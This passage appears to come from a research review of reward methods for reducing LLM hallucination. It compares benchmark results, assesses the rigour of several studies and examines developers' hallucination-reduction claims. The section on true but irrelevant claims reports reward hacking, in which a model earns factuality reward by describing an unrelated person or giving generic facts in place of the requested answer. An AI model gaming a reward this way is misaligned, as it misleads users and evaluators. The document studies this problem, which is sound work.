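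| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 0.324 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 0.326 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 0.291 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 0.342 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.036 | 10.1% |

No method significantly improved on the untrained model, except in two results for long answers. Both are for biographies, scored after irrelevant claims were removed. In the first, FAITH reached a precision of 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model. But because its training answers were short, FAITH had learned to answer in about three words, even when a request needed a page. Its biographies contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

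The second result is FactGRPO's F1 score of 0.342, compared with 0.325. This improves the balance between precision and the number of supported claims, but the gain is small and depends on an arbitrary target for the number of claims. For biographies, F1@K used a target of 20, the median in an earlier set of answers. Including the latest FactGRPO answers raised the median to 23, and the gain was no longer significant.

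The results for short questions show larger changes, which the significance tests partly miss because they compare only correct answers. FLAME gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA while losing almost no correct ones. FactGRPO gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model. Both changes had already appeared after fine-tuning, when 11.1% of FLAME's answers and 53.0% of FactGRPO's were wrong.

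In the methods with a separate fine-tuning stage, the training after that stage made no significant difference to accuracy on short questions, which changed by at most 0.7 points, or to precision and F1 on long answers, which changed by less than 3 points.

### Claims that are true but irrelevant

VeriScore and most of FactGRPO's reward give credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. In an early run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. It wrote that it knew little about this person and described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead, earning 0.67 out of 1 for factuality. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it gave general facts about garden design and earned 0.93.

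Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. They call this reward hacking. The reward does permit it, but there is little sign that training made irrelevant claims more common. Among the methods that wrote long answers, the share of biographies with such claims ranged from 36% to 46%, with FactGRPO at the low end. Removing these claims lowered precision on biographies by 4.1 points for FactGRPO and 6.8 for the untrained model. On general instructions, FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model, 15.3 points compared with 12.7.

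The filter lowered precision for all methods that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These figures are probably too high, because an LLM labelled which claims were irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the LLM's labels. Where the two agreed, their label matched the LLM's for 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed.

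VeriScore had a similar weakness. The researchers agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates held for all biography claims, the untrained model's true precision would be about 57%, rather than the 35% VeriScore measured. A verifier this strict can still detect a large improvement, but it may hide a small one or favour a particular style of writing.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the evidence used. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. The main finding of no improvement leaves out this further gain, though Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

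### Why Meta's result remains open

The FactGRPO run had 400 updates, about a tenth of the published training. It also trained only a small set of extra weights added to the model (an adapter), whereas Meta trained all the weights. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate, but this one used Meta's. The average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 updates to 0.718 over the last 80, so the policy had hardly begun to optimize it. The run therefore doesn't refute the original result, as Amatya and colleagues acknowledge.

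Shorter reinforcement learning can't explain the whole difference, though, because the results already differed after fine-tuning. In Meta's experiments, fine-tuning alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the reproduction, fine-tuning on the same 3,000 examples barely changed it, from 35.1% to 35.3%. The two teams used different sets of biography prompts, and their figures for the same untrained Llama model differ by about 9 points, so some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Testing Meta's trained model with both sets of prompts would help to show how much.

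The other methods raise a similar doubt, because training mostly failed to increase their rewards. When Amatya and colleagues scored each method's answers using its own reward, FLAME's answers scored lower than the untrained model's and KnowRL's scored about the same. FactGRPO's scored higher because the other models' answers lacked its required format. Only FactAlign showed a real gain, and it was small. The common benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the rewards, though it is good evidence that these recipes don't work well with small adapters and short training.

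Each of the five methods had only one training run on the common benchmark. Even so, the tests could detect an F1 difference of less than 2 points, so an improvement in precision as large as the one Meta published would have been obvious.

### How well the main studies test their rewards

The table grades five studies on six requirements. "No" means that the study doesn't report it.

| Study | Preference reward for comparison | Independent judge | Human check of results | Abstention | Repeated runs | Significance tests |
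|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (Meta's reward) | No | Partly: different models, same VeriScore method | No | No | No | No |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues (Binary RAR) | Yes, an LLM's overall rating | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| *From Refuse to Richness* | No | Partly: same instructions as in training | No | No | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues (HARPO) | Partly: different training data | No, for hallucination | No | No | No | No |
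| Amatya and colleagues (reproduction) | Partly: for FLAME only | Partly: VeriScore also supplied FactGRPO's reward | Yes, 300 claims | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these studies repeated its training runs, which is the most serious gap because it affects every comparison. Small differences between rewards are therefore weak evidence, while large differences that appear in several models are more convincing.

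*From Refuse to Richness* comes closest to isolating the reward's effect. It compares five rewards using the same starting model, prompts and training settings, then repeats the comparison on a second model. However, each test set has only 256 prompts, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The near-doubling of Qwen's average grounding under the grounding-only reward is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, but the difference of 0.015 between grounding plus coverage and the combined reward could be. The study also lacks a version trained on preferences alone, so it can't show whether any of these rewards beats one overall judgement.

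The Binary RAR study does include such a version, trained on the same prompts, and it hallucinated slightly more in long answers than the original model. The tests used the same instructions for extracting and checking claims as the VeriScore reward. That should have favoured the VeriScore version, which makes Binary RAR's lead on long answers more convincing.

Even here, the preference reward was a weak baseline. It came from a prompted LLM, whose rating in one published example rose by only 0.1 when the researchers corrected a factual error. A reward model trained on a large set of human comparisons might do better. FLAME's comparison supports the same conclusion as Binary RAR's, since preference training lowered accuracy in both the original and the reproduction. But there too, the model rated its own answers.

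### Reductions reported by developers

Developers have reported larger and more recent improvements, but they say much less about what caused them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of ChatGPT's new default model, reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in internal tests on high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

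The announcement doesn't give the number of prompts or the underlying rates. The 52.5% drop could mean that false claims fell from 20% of all claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. It could also refer to the number of false claims rather than their share. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter and less wordy. If they contained 30% fewer claims, the number of false claims would fall by 30% even if accuracy stayed the same, and the error rate would have to fall by only about a third to bring the total drop to 52.5%.

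Testing on the flagged conversations may also favour the new model. Users flag a conversation because a model got something wrong, so the set contains the questions that earlier models handled worst. A new model with different weaknesses could do better on them even if it made as many mistakes elsewhere.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how it rewarded factual accuracy in training, or whether it used separate scores. It does say that the new model is more capable in general and better at deciding when to search the web, and either change could reduce hallucination. A model that searches at the right moment will make fewer false claims even if its training reward stays the same. OpenAI also doesn't say on the page whether the two models share a base model or training data.

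The 4.2% hallucination rate that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra in September also doesn't show whether the reward caused any improvement, because a new generation of models almost certainly differs from the last in much more than its reward. Outsiders can measure whether a release hallucinates less than its predecessor, but only the developer can train the same model with and without a factuality score and publish both results.
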